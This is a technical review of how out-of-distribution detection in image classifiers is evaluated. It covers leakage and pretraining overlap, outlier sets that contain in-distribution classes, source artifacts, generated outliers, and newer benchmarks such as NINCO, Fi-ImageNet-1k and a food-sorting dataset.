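*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) checked 24 standard combinations of a classifier and an outlier set for leakage, and flagged none of the 18 far-OOD ones. This result is less reassuring than it looks because the audit was designed to find a different problem.

Balachandran found that a benchmark of scanned documents labeled memos as outliers, even though the classifier had trained on memos and its detector had used their embeddings as examples of normal data. The detector correctly treated the memos as normal, so it scored 32.6%, well below chance. With memos removed from training, the same method scored 91.1%.

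The audit flags a test as showing that pattern if a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups separates outliers from ID images with an AUROC of at least 95%, while the better of two distance-based detectors stays below 65%. This rule caught 18 of 20 leaks that Balachandran created on purpose and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean tests. Among the 24 standard combinations, it flagged only a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the pair rather than a leak.

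The audit tests for a leak that makes scores too low, whereas Krumpl and colleagues worry that pretraining makes them too high. Its rule only flags scores below 65%, so it can't flag a near-perfect score, whatever data the network was pretrained on. All the audited networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which shares classes with Textures, one of the outlier sets, and the audit could not detect that overlap.

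### Removing the outliers from the pretraining data

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having seen the outliers. An experiment that did would pretrain the same ViT three times: on all of ImageNet-21k, on a version without the outlier classes and any classes that closely resemble them, and on a version with the same number of classes and images removed, but from unrelated classes. The third version is needed because pretraining on less data might produce worse features regardless of which classes are missing. Each network would then go through the same fine-tuning and tests several times to average out chance differences.

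If the high scores come from familiarity with the outliers, detection should get worse when the outliers' classes are removed from the pretraining data, but not when unrelated classes are removed. If the scores come from general features, detection should work about equally well after either removal. Similar images in other classes also have to be removed, because deleting the class "honeycomb" achieves little if other photographs of honeycombs remain under "beehive".

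The choice of test matters too. SVHN would be a poor choice with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, because detectors without pretraining already reach 99.5%, so removing digits from the pretraining data could hardly lower the score. CIFAR-100 against Places365 leaves more room for a drop, since Fort and colleagues raised the score from 82% to 94%. However, CIFAR-100 has its own classes for forests and the sea, so removing scenes could also make the network worse at its ID classes. CIFAR-10 has no scene classes and would avoid this problem, but the gain to explain there is only about three points, from 95.3% to 98.5%.

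Another check requires no new pretraining. Bitterwolf and colleagues have already sorted 400 Textures images by whether they show an ImageNet-1k class, so anyone with a fine-tuned CIFAR-100 detector could compare its errors on the two groups. As with NINCO, one group might be harder, so the comparison should include a network without pretraining. If pretraining reduced the errors equally in both groups, familiarity with ImageNet-1k classes would be unlikely to explain the high scores on Textures, although the images without an ImageNet-1k class could still overlap with the rest of ImageNet-21k.

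## How sound are the test sets?

Flaws in a set of test outliers can make a detector's score too high or too low. If the outliers come from a different source than the in-distribution (ID) images, a detector can separate them by resolution or style instead of content, which inflates its score. The score will be too low if some of the "outliers" actually show an ID class, because a detector loses points for correctly accepting them. Several of the usual test sets may have both faults.

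### Outliers from a different source

The clearest problem is in the photographs from LSUN and ImageNet that researchers shrank to 32 × 32 pixels for testing CIFAR classifiers. Shrinking a photograph from 256 pixels across to 32 turns every block of 64 pixels into one. Good resizing software averages each block, but some programs copy only one or a few of its pixels, which leaves jagged edges and speckle. In 2020 the researchers who developed CSI, the contrastive method mentioned earlier, found such artificial noise in the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet sets. They warned that a detector could pick out these images using simple image statistics, without recognizing what they show.

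Consistent with this warning, Sastry and Oore's score fell seven points when they replaced shrunken LSUN photographs with small crops, which keep their original pixels. The share of wrongly ranked pairs was almost ten times as high for the crops. The score therefore depended heavily on how the images were prepared, though resizing may not explain the whole difference, because a crop might show a patch of wall where a shrunken photograph shows the entire room.

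Resolution can't explain the scores on SVHN house numbers in the same way, since CIFAR and SVHN images are both 32 pixels wide. The scores also stayed high when Barkley and colleagues gave every image the same resolution. But SVHN images also differ from CIFAR photographs in that one or two digits fill the frame, usually on a plain background. Resizing doesn't remove that difference, so this pair of datasets can't show whether a detector responds to the digits or to the plain background.

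Separating the effect of content from that of look requires outliers that differ from the ID images in content but not in look. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) takes such outliers from ImageNet-21k, which was collected in much the same way as ImageNet-1k. In its experiments, detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift (a change in look) than to new classes, and recent detection scores were little better than MSP at recognising new classes. A detector that responds mainly to look could pass most far-OOD tests, but it might also reject a pencil sketch of an ID class, such as a dog.

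In more recent measurements, the error rate depends heavily on the choice of outliers. When Rozumnyi and colleagues tested a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, it accepted 1.5% of the iNaturalist plants as in-distribution but 33.5% of the ImageNet-OOD images, with the best of 21 detection scores chosen for each set. Hardly any of these images show an ID class, so mislabelled outliers can't explain the gap. Source cues might explain it, but so might content, because ImageNet-1k is mostly animals and objects, and few of its classes resemble a wild plant.

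Rozumnyi and colleagues also point out that even ImageNet-OOD was produced by a different process from ImageNet-1k, so it may still give detectors a cue.

### Outliers made to order

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that the popular tests are saturated, with scores so close to the maximum that a better detector could hardly score higher. Their main example is Fort and colleagues' transformer. Researchers at the Politecnico di Torino have made a similar complaint about tests of foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data), so they built a new benchmark.

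Mukhoti and colleagues' solution is to generate outliers from the ID data itself. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into images while a second network tries to tell those images from real ones. They add two terms to the generator's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x, G(z)) - \lambda_s\,\mathrm{MI}(G(z))$$

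LPIPS measures how different two images look, using the internal activity of a pretrained network. Making it small keeps the generated image visually close to a training image $x$. MI, or mutual information, measures how much a group of $T$ classifiers disagree about an image:

$$\mathrm{MI}(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t(y \mid x)\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H\big(p_t(y \mid x)\big)$$

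Here $p_t$ is the set of class probabilities from classifier $t$, and $H$ is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. If one classifier gives "cat" a probability of 1 and another gives "dog" a probability of 1, each has an entropy of zero, but their average is split evenly and has an entropy of 0.69, so the MI is 0.69. If both classifiers give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, their average has the same entropy as each of them, so the MI is zero.

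The generator is therefore meant to produce images that look like the training data but make the classifiers disagree. Mukhoti and colleagues then discard images whose MI is too low, because these may show an ID class, and images whose MI is too high, because these are too unlike the training data. For ImageNet, they keep images with MI between 0.4 and 0.8.

These generated images are harder to detect than the usual outliers. Four ViTs trained to classify ImageNet scored AUROCs of 85% to 91% on ImageNet-O, itself a difficult set, but 77% to 85% on the generated images, a drop of 7 to 9 points for each model. A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100 fell further, from 81% on SVHN and 79% on CIFAR-10 to 56% on the generated images.

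Some of that drop follows from how Mukhoti and colleagues chose the images. MI is high only when classifiers predict different classes, each with fairly high confidence. A single classifier's confidence is misleading on such images, and the scores in the ViT comparison measure that confidence. The images also contain patches of the original classes in an odd order and show no recognisable object, so they are a poor stand-in for an unlisted species of seal.

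Mukhoti and colleagues reply that an outlier doesn't have to show a real object to be useful. Networks that did better on the generated images broadly also did better on the usual test sets. If that holds generally, the generated images rank networks the same way but leave more room for scores to improve. That makes them a convenient test, but it also suggests that the older tests had not ranked the networks badly.

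Training the CIFAR-100 network to make low-confidence predictions on these images also raised its AUROC on house numbers from 81% to 87%, even though the images look nothing like house numbers. Doing the same with CIFAR-10 images raised it only to 83%.

Mukhoti and colleagues designed these images to look like the training data, so they are near-OOD. Results on them don't show whether the near-perfect far-OOD scores reflect real ability.

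### Outliers that show an ID class

The opposite fault is ID contamination, where the supposed outliers include images of ID classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found in their audit that contamination ranged from 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants to 59.5% of the Places images. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

Contamination happens in two ways. A whole category can overlap with an ID class, as the Places category "hayfield" does with the ImageNet class "hay". An ID object can also appear in a picture of something else, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra in the texture category "striped". Comparing class names can catch only the overlapping categories. After other researchers had removed four texture categories, including honeycombs and spider webs, 20.0% of the remaining images still showed an ID class.

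Sets drawn from ImageNet-21k are especially prone to this, because its labels can overlap with those of ImageNet-1k without matching them. For example, ImageNet-1k has no "police dog" class, but most pictures with that label show German shepherds, which do have a class. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a test that is both clean and difficult requires looking at every image. An automatic filter would itself need to be a strong out-of-distribution detector.

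Contamination lowers the scores of good classifiers most. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. Oranges are an ImageNet-1k class, and a ViT recognised them with enough confidence to accept the image. ResNet-50, a weaker convolutional network, misclassified the bat as a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that its detector rejected the image. The test counts the photograph as an outlier, so it scores the ViT as wrong and ResNet-50 as right, although only the ViT identified an object correctly.

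Contamination can also hide differences between detection scores. The table shows the share of images that a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k accepted as ID, before and after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated and unclear images.

| Outlier set | MSP, before | Mahalanobis, before | MSP, after | Mahalanobis, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 58.3% | 39.9% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 49.5% | 40.7% | 16.3% |

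On the original Places sample the two scores look almost equally bad. On the cleaned sample Mahalanobis distance is about eight points better.

The audit's rule is strict because it counts an ID object anywhere in the picture. Someone who wants to know a photograph's main subject might prefer a detector to reject the flying fox image, even if it contains oranges. The strict rule does no harm when building a clean test, because it removes disputed images from the test. But 59.5% is probably more than the share of Places images that every user would want accepted.

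### How low can the error go?

Contamination limits how low an honest error rate can be. Suppose a share $c$ of the test images show an ID class, and the detector accepts a share $a$ of these and a share $f$ of the true outliers. The measured error is then

$$E = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

The usual threshold accepts 95% of ordinary ID images. If the contaminated images score like them, $a$ is 0.95, and even a perfect detector, with $f = 0$, has a measured error of $0.95c$. For Places, this minimum is 0.95 × 59.5%, or 56.5%.

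Real detectors often score below the floor. The next table compares that floor with Rozumnyi and colleagues' 2026 results for EVA02-L, a large vision transformer trained first to predict hidden parts of images and then on ImageNet-21k labels. Each error is the lowest from any of 21 detection scores on that set. The cleaned samples are those Bitterwolf and colleagues checked.

| Outlier set | Images showing an ID class | Floor | EVA02-L, full set | EVA02-L, cleaned sample |
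|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36.3% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 25.6% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
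| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

Nine of the 11 errors on full sets are below the floor, which means that the contaminated images do not score like ordinary ID images. In the Species sample, 228 of the 400 images showed an ID class. With Mahalanobis distance, Bitterwolf and colleagues' ViT accepted 198 of the 400 images (49.5%), including 28 of the 172 true outliers (16.3%). It therefore accepted 170 of the 228 contaminated images, or 75% instead of the 95% expected for ordinary ID images, and this brought the measured error below the floor of 54.2%.

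A detector may well reject more of these images than usual, because the ID object may be small, half hidden or in the background. The photograph also comes from another source, so a detector that responds to how an image looks may reject it for the wrong reason. The two faults then partly cancel, and the measured error can look reasonable even though the test is wrong in both directions.

Picking the best of 21 scores for each set lowers the errors further. On a contaminated set, a score gets the lowest error partly by rejecting ID images. The best score on Places was NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with logits. Its error of 25.3% means that it accepted at most 43% of the contaminated images, even if it accepted nothing else. On the cleaned sample, the best score was the Mahalanobis distance with normalised embeddings.

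The floor is better treated as a warning than as a strict limit. A detector can score below it, but only by rejecting contaminated images more often than ordinary ID images. On a contaminated test set, a further fall in the error may not mean better detection.

### Does contamination affect the CIFAR results?

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for ImageNet-1k classes in the test sets, but a set that is contaminated for one classifier may be clean for another. Textures, for example, contains honeycombs, which are a class in ImageNet-1k but not in CIFAR-10.

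AUROC gives a rough check on contamination. A contaminated image that scores like an ordinary ID image will be ranked correctly against ID images only half the time, so if a fraction $c$ of the OOD test images are like this, AUROC can be at most $1 - c/2$. Fort and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector reached 99.97% on Textures, so at most about 0.06% of the texture images could behave like ID images. Pictures of house numbers contain almost no CIFAR classes, so contamination shouldn't matter much there either.

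Places365 scenes can contain CIFAR-100 classes, which include outdoor scenes as well as beds, chairs and tables, which are common in photographs of rooms. Fort and colleagues' detector flagged 29.2% of ID images at the threshold that caught 95% of the Places365 scenes. Suppose 7% of the scenes got scores like those of ID images and the detector separated all the others perfectly. To catch 95% of the scenes, it would have to flag two-sevenths of that 7%, and it would then flag about 29% of ID images as well.

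Contamination of only 7% could produce that entire poor result. It would not fully explain the AUROC of 93.95%, because the maximum at 7% contamination is 96.5%. None of these audits counted CIFAR-100 classes in Places365, so the true share is unknown, and small background objects may be hard to make out in CIFAR-sized images. But the 2021 detectors scored worst on Places365, and some of their apparent errors there may have been correct.

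### Checking every image

To build NINCO after their audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues started with candidate classes they expected to be difficult and varied. They checked dictionary definitions and biological classifications to make sure that none fell under an ImageNet-1k class. If an ID class had several names, an outlier could not fit any of those names. For example, they excluded the Sumatran orangutan because one name of the ID class is "orangutan", although the scientific name beside it refers only to the Bornean species. Northern elephant seals would pass because they lack the external ears of a sea lion.

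They then inspected every image themselves. They removed an image if any part of an ID object was visible, if they couldn't decide, or if the outlier was missing, as in wildlife photographs that show only tracks. Their software displayed a ViT's top five predictions for each image to help them remember the 1,000 classes.

That last aid could slightly favour ViTs. It makes the checkers more likely to notice ID objects that a ViT recognises than those that only other networks recognise, and a ViT would lose points for accepting images of the objects it recognises. Bitterwolf and colleagues don't measure this effect, but it is probably small because they looked at every image.

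The choice of classes is a bigger limitation. Nobody can draw a random sample from everything a classifier might encounter, so an average over NINCO's 64 classes describes those classes and not outliers in general. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the error for every class, so that readers can look up the kinds of outlier they expect. Their ViT with Mahalanobis distance accepted 27.5% of outliers on average, but it accepted none of the California pitcher plants and 91% of the cat-faced spiders, which it often classified as barn spiders.

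### Outliers from inside ImageNet

By September 2026, results on the older sets had improved greatly. With the best score for each set, EVA02-L accepted 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants, 5.8% of OpenImage-O, 12.2% of the 11 cleaned samples combined and 16.9% of NINCO. It accepted 65.0% of Fi-ImageNet-1k, Rozumnyi and colleagues' set.

That set consists of labelling mistakes. An earlier project, ReImageNet, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images and found that 2,597 fit none of the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave these to two experienced annotators, who saw each image with its original label, a description by the language model GPT-5.4 and the results of a reverse image search. They also saw the ImageNet-1k classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image, and the classes that people often confuse with the original label.

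If the two annotators agreed on an image, their verdict stood. If not, a third joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed. This process produced 655 outliers with 522 different labels. Another 962 images showed an ID class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Human judgments of ImageNet images are evidently unreliable, since the new annotators found an ImageNet-1k class in 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as showing none.

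This construction removes most of the source cues, because the outliers and the ID images went through the same collection process, though Rozumnyi and colleagues note that some visual differences may remain. The construction also makes the set near-OOD. Every image had once passed a human check as a member of an ID class, usually because it resembles that class. Just over half of the outliers are close relatives of their original class, such as a black-footed cat labelled "lynx" or a concert tuba labelled "French horn". Others are looser matches, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

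The table shows each network's lowest error on a far-OOD set and two near-OOD sets, again with the best of 21 scores chosen separately for each entry. Accuracy is measured on the relabelled validation images.

| Network | Accuracy | iNaturalist plants (far) | NINCO (near) | Fi-ImageNet-1k (near) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k only | 84.9% | 31.4% | 59.4% | 80.2% |
| SwinV2-B | 89.2% | 1.3% | 32.0% | 73.3% |
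| ConvNeXt-B | 89.1% | 1.7% | 26.3% | 69.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.3% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 69.0% |
| DINOv2-g, frozen | 89.1% | 0.9% | 29.3% | 68.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 90.3% | 0.8% | 17.0% | 67.8% |
| EVA02-L | 91.5% | 1.2% | 16.9% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, frozen | 90.1% | 1.4% | 18.1% | 64.4% |

The iNaturalist plants no longer work as a test for the seven networks with large-scale pretraining, because they can't measure further progress. The networks' errors all lie between 0.8% and 1.7%, below the floor of 2.4%, and the best score for EVA02-L accepted about two of the 383 images in the cleaned sample.

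But the plants are not easy for every detector. ResNet-50, the only network here without large-scale pretraining, accepted 31.4% of them even with its best score. If the test were simply weak, ResNet-50 should have come much closer to the others. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, by contrast, convolutional networks without pretraining did as well as transformers. ResNet-50 is also smaller and less accurate than the rest, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap. ImageNet-21k also contains many plants, so overlap with the pretraining data is again a concern.

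The high errors on Fi-ImageNet-1k are consistent with the low ones on the plants, because telling a black-footed cat from a lynx is a different task from telling a wildflower from everything in ImageNet-1k. The small sample doesn't explain the high errors either, since the standard error with 655 images is about 1.9 percentage points, and EVA02-L's error on this set is 16.8 points higher than on the next hardest.

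The 655 outliers make up 1.3% of the validation images. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not check the training images, but if the same share of those are outliers, about 16,000 of the 1.2 million show something outside the 1,000 classes. A network trained on black-footed cats labelled "lynx" learns to treat them as lynxes, and their embeddings help define what a normal lynx looks like. The detector is still wrong when it accepts such a cat as normal, but some of these errors may come from wrong training labels rather than from any weakness at spotting unfamiliar images.

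The mistakes had also affected older tests, which counted these 655 photographs as ID images. The usual threshold allows a detector to reject 5% of ID images, so correctly rejecting all 655 would account for more than a quarter of the rejections allowed.

### The best score for each test

All the 2026 errors above are for the best of 21 scores, which Rozumnyi and colleagues chose by its error on the test outliers. This makes the errors optimistic, because an operator has to choose one score before the outliers arrive. The best score for EVA02-L was different on each of four test sets. It was ViM on the iNaturalist plants, normalised Mahalanobis distance on NINCO, NECO on ImageNet-OOD and a score based on neuron activity on ImageNet-1k-OOD.

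Choosing a score after seeing the test results also favors scores that were lucky on that test. If several are about equally good, chance will tend to have lowered the measured error of the one that comes out best. The effect is largest on small samples. The cleaned part of the easy Semantic Shift Benchmark has 151 images, so one image changes the error by 0.7 percentage points.

Rozumnyi and colleagues give one comparison that uses the same score on every test set. With relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings, EVA02-L's error on Fi-ImageNet-1k was still 65.0%, but its error on the hardest of the older sets was 53.0%, up from 48.2% with the best score for that set. The gap between the two sets therefore shrank from 16.8 to 12.0 points.

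A bad choice of score can raise the error by far more than five points. With the frozen DINOv3 network, relative Mahalanobis distance on normalised embeddings accepted 64.4% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k outliers, the lowest error of any supervised network. Plain Mahalanobis distance, the score behind the 2021 results, accepted 93.0% with the same network.

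## Do the results hold for far outliers that are not web photographs?

If pretrained transformers have a general ability to detect far outliers, that ability should extend to images that don't come from the web and to classifiers of things other than everyday objects. Apart from house numbers, nearly all the far outliers so far have been ordinary photographs. Researchers have also tried computer-generated images, foreign objects in a food-sorting machine, and classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue slides. The transformers do very well on some of these tests and badly on others, often depending on which detection score is used.

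### Blank frames, stripes and noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 sets of simple computer-generated images for testing ImageNet-1k classifiers, in addition to NINCO, their hand-checked set of outliers. Four sets contain images of one solid colour (black, white, grey or random). Others contain coloured stripes, random pixels, smooth clouds of colour, or real photographs with their pixels shuffled. A broken or covered camera could produce some of these. Each set has 400 images. A good detector should pass all 17 sets, which means accepting at most 10% of the images in each set at the threshold that lets 95% of ID images pass.

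Many detectors that did well on photographs failed several of these tests. ViM, Mahalanobis distance and relative Mahalanobis distance each failed more than one test on at least 21 of the 26 networks. But with the two ViTs pretrained only on ImageNet-21k, Mahalanobis distance rejected all 6,800 images. The 2021 experiments also used Mahalanobis distance with this type of network.

Other pretrained transformers did much worse with that score. Two versions of DeiT3, which differs from the ViTs only in its training recipe, failed six tests each. SwinV2 failed 13, and four ViTs that started from CLIP failed between seven and 16. But BiT, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, passed every test. Neither the architecture nor the pretraining data alone explains which models passed.

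The choice of score matters just as much. One of the two successful ViTs accepted every white image and 46% of the grey ones when ViM replaced Mahalanobis distance. BiT failed 11 tests with MSP. A detector that passes every test can also do poorly on other outliers. With the nearest-neighbour score, the same ViT passed all 17 tests but accepted 62.7% of the NINCO outliers, the worst result among the 11 scores tested with it.

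The success of ViT with Mahalanobis distance is good evidence of real ability. ImageNet-21k has no class for random pixels, so familiarity with the outlier classes can't explain it, and the test isn't trivially easy, since so many detectors fail it. But the evidence covers only a narrow range of images. The 400 white images differ only in size and file format, so they amount to little more than one image. An operator could also catch blank frames by checking the pixel values, without a neural network.

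These images imitate faults rather than attacks. In a separate 2022 paper, Fort showed that small, deliberate changes to an image can defeat even strong ViT detectors.

### Foreign objects in a food-sorting machine

Krumpl and colleagues built ICONIC-444 from 3.1 million images taken by a prototype sorting machine. A vibrating conveyor feeds small objects onto a chute, and a camera photographs each one as it falls past a blue light. The dataset has 387 classes of food, from wheat varieties to sweets, and 57 classes of other objects, such as glass and stones. It is also very clean, as checkers found only 25 unexpected objects in almost 64,000 images, 144 from each class.

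The benchmark has four classification tasks: seven classes of almonds, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of food. Each task comes with four groups of outliers:

- Near outliers are foods that don't belong to the task.
- Far outliers are objects that aren't food.
- "Extreme" outliers are photographs from ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures.
- Synthetic outliers are 25 types of computer-generated images, mostly taken from earlier tests.

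The labels "far" and "extreme" don't have their usual meanings here. The far outliers went through the same machine as the food, so they have the same background and resolution and differ mainly in content. They would count as near-OOD under the first version of OpenOOD. The extreme outliers resemble an ordinary far-OOD test because they differ from the food in both content and look. Comparing the two groups gives some idea of how much a detector depends on the difference in look.

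In the main experiments, Krumpl and colleagues compared 22 detection scores on two small networks they trained from scratch, the convolutional ResNet18 and a compact transformer. The table gives the share of outliers accepted at the thresholds that accept 95% and 99% of ID images, averaged over both networks and all four tasks.

| Score | Far, 95% | Far, 99% | Web photographs, 95% | Web photographs, 99% |
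|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 19.75% | 36.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ViM | 32.42% | 56.64% | 15.92% | 31.44% |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.64% | 57.85% | 18.93% | 38.97% |
| Mahalanobis | 36.92% | 58.31% | 20.35% | 35.52% |
| MSP | 60.65% | 82.50% | 57.20% | 75.84% |

Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix score was the best of the 22 in every group. It rejected nearly all the web photographs but accepted a fifth of the foreign objects from the machine. On the almond task, ResNet18 with this score accepted 90.6% of the wood pellets and 57.6% of the cigarette butts, though a person would be unlikely to mistake a cigarette butt for an almond. It also accepted 31.6% of one class of glass shards, which it confused with similarly shaped almond shells.

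### Why 99% and not 95%?

Krumpl and colleagues argue that the usual threshold is unsuitable for industry because it throws away 5% of the good product, which is normally unacceptable. A threshold that keeps 99% of the good product lets more foreign objects through. With the Gram-matrix score, the share that pass rises from about 20% to about 37%.

A detector that does well at the 95% threshold can also do badly at 99%. OpenMax, another of the 22 scores, accepted 36.4% of the far outliers at the 95% threshold, almost as few as nearest neighbours. At 99% it accepted 80.3%, compared with 57.9% for nearest neighbours. The AUROCs of the two scores differ by only two points (90.5% and 92.5%), so AUROC shows little of the difference at 99%.

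Setting the stricter threshold requires many ID test images, because its position depends only on the lowest-scoring 1%. Krumpl and colleagues say that ICONIC-444 is the first dataset large enough. That is doubtful, since 500 of the 50,000 ImageNet-1k validation images would fall below the threshold. In their almond task, which has about 2,700 ID test images, only about 27 would.

### Pretrained networks on the almond task

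Those experiments don't test the 2021 detectors, because their networks had no pretraining. In a supplement, Krumpl and colleagues fine-tuned larger pretrained networks on the almond task and tested six of the scores. Both ViTs and the larger ConvNeXt (ConvNeXt-T) were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or its subset ImageNet-12k, then trained on ImageNet-1k before the fine-tuning. The table shows the share of outliers accepted at the 95% threshold.

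| Network | Pretraining | Gram matrices, far | ViM, far | MSP, far | ViM, web photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-P | None | 22.44% | 86.74% | 84.08% | 7.23% |
| ConvNeXt-P | ImageNet-1k | 40.16% | 31.12% | 56.42% | 0.19% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-12k | 41.68% | 21.64% | 56.09% | 0.00% |
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet-21k | 19.66% | 47.55% | 70.68% | 4.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21k | 24.29% | 44.87% | 80.77% | 0.00% |

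With ViM, the larger ViT rejected almost every web photograph but accepted 45% of the foreign objects. An ordinary far-OOD test would have made this detector look nearly perfect. It accepted only slightly more of the near outliers, which are other foods (53%). When outliers share the background and resolution of the ID images, a greater difference in content helps the detector surprisingly little. However, the near group is loosely defined and includes sweets and pasta that may look no more like an almond than a pebble does.

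This is the clearest sign so far that the usual tests are too easy. Krumpl and colleagues did not try Mahalanobis distance on the pretrained networks, so it isn't a direct test of the 2021 method. Mahalanobis distance could have done better than ViM, as it did on the white images.

Pretraining did help, even with these unfamiliar objects. Krumpl and colleagues trained only one network, ConvNeXt-P, both with and without it. Pretraining on ImageNet-1k cut the error on far outliers by 56 points with ViM and by 28 with MSP. ImageNet-1k probably contains few pictures of stones falling past a blue light, so most of this gain presumably comes from better general features. With the Gram-matrix score, though, pretraining nearly doubled the error.

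Krumpl and colleagues suspect that familiarity adds to the gain on web photographs, some of which come from ImageNet's own test images. The MSP results are consistent with this, because pretraining reduced the error on these photographs by 42 points, more than on the foreign objects. The ViM results can't test this, because ViM accepted only 7% of the web photographs even without pretraining, which left little room for improvement.

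CLIP did worst. Krumpl and colleagues first used it without further training, comparing each image with written descriptions of the almond classes. Even with improved descriptions, it classified only 34.7% of the almonds correctly. Its AUROC was 37.5% on foreign objects and 22.9% on web photographs, so it usually rated a web photograph as more almond-like than an actual almond. A version adapted with 16 training images reached 78.5% accuracy but still accepted 90.7% of the foreign objects. Pretraining on hundreds of millions of web images evidently isn't enough for a model to identify what is normal on a sorting machine.

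Results on synthetic images depend strongly on the ID classes. With MSP, Bitterwolf and colleagues' ViT-B for ImageNet-1k accepted as ID at most 4.2% of the images in any of their 17 sets. Krumpl and colleagues' ViT-B, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k but fine-tuned on almonds, accepted 86% of a largely similar collection.

### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

These failures may be examples of what Yang and colleagues call domain-sensitivity collapse, in which a network trained on images with a similar overall appearance loses the features that encode that appearance.

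Their simplest argument for it uses a linear network with two classes. Write an image as

$$x = y\,a + s$$

where $y$ is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, $a$ is the direction that separates them, and $s$ is everything unrelated to the class. The network computes an embedding $z = Ax$, and training penalises large entries in the matrix $A$. Any part of $A$ that responds to directions at right angles to $a$ adds to the penalty without improving classification, so the best $A$ leaves it out. If an outlier differs from a training image only by a shift $\delta$ at right angles to $a$, its embedding is

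$$A(x+\delta) = Ax + A\delta = Ax$$

The two embeddings are identical, so no score based on them can tell the images apart.

Deep networks are not linear, so Yang and colleagues measured how many directions their embeddings use. If $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\right)$$

Variance spread equally over five directions gives an effective rank of 5. The means of six classes can differ in at most five directions. The embeddings of a ResNet-50 trained on six types of colon tissue had 2,048 dimensions but an effective rank of 5.2. In six of the eight datasets they studied, Yang and colleagues found that the effective rank was close to the number of classes, which they call severe collapse.

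They also prove that common detection scores will barely distinguish outliers from ID images if the two groups look alike in the directions that separate the classes and neither varies much in any other direction. The proof is of limited use because whether outliers meet the second condition is an open question. In nearly all of Yang and colleagues' measurements, outliers varied more outside the class directions than ID images did. This signal had weakened but not disappeared, which may be why Mahalanobis distance made about half as many errors as MSP with ResNet-50.

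### Medical slides, satellite images and rocks

The experiments cover two medical datasets, satellite images, clothing, food, yoga poses, rocks and garbage. Yang and colleagues held back about a third of the classes in each dataset as near outliers. They used the same far outliers for every dataset: MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365, both CIFAR sets, small ImageNet photographs and chest X-rays.

The table shows results for a small DINOv2 transformer, either frozen or fine-tuned on the ID classes. Each error is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the outliers, as in Fort and colleagues' experiments.

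| ID images | Frozen, Mahalanobis, far | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis, far | Fine-tuned, MSP, far | Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.35% | 0.06% | 13.11% | 37.18% |
| Kidney tissue | 0.00% | 0.16% | 77.34% | 87.12% |
| Satellite images | 0.19% | 4.34% | 19.55% | 36.85% |
| Clothing | 0.95% | 4.86% | 52.15% | 67.59% |
| Garbage | 0.10% | 29.38% | 58.89% | 73.12% |
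| Food | 0.67% | 37.32% | 53.48% | 76.49% |
| Yoga poses | 1.70% | 47.56% | 68.75% | 83.58% |
| Rocks | 7.20% | 59.78% | 83.01% | 87.51% |

The medical results with Mahalanobis distance are as good as any in the 2021 experiments. The colon detector flags about one tissue image in 1,700 when it catches 95% of the far outliers. With MSP, the kidney detector would flag three quarters of its normal images to catch the same share of far outliers.

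Most of these far outliers would seldom reach a pathology laboratory. A new type of tissue is more likely to appear, and the detector is much less useful for that. To catch 95% of images from the unseen kidney classes, it would have to flag 87% of the familiar images. Yang and colleagues pool the chest X-rays with the other far outliers, so their results don't show separately how well a medical classifier recognises a different kind of medical image.

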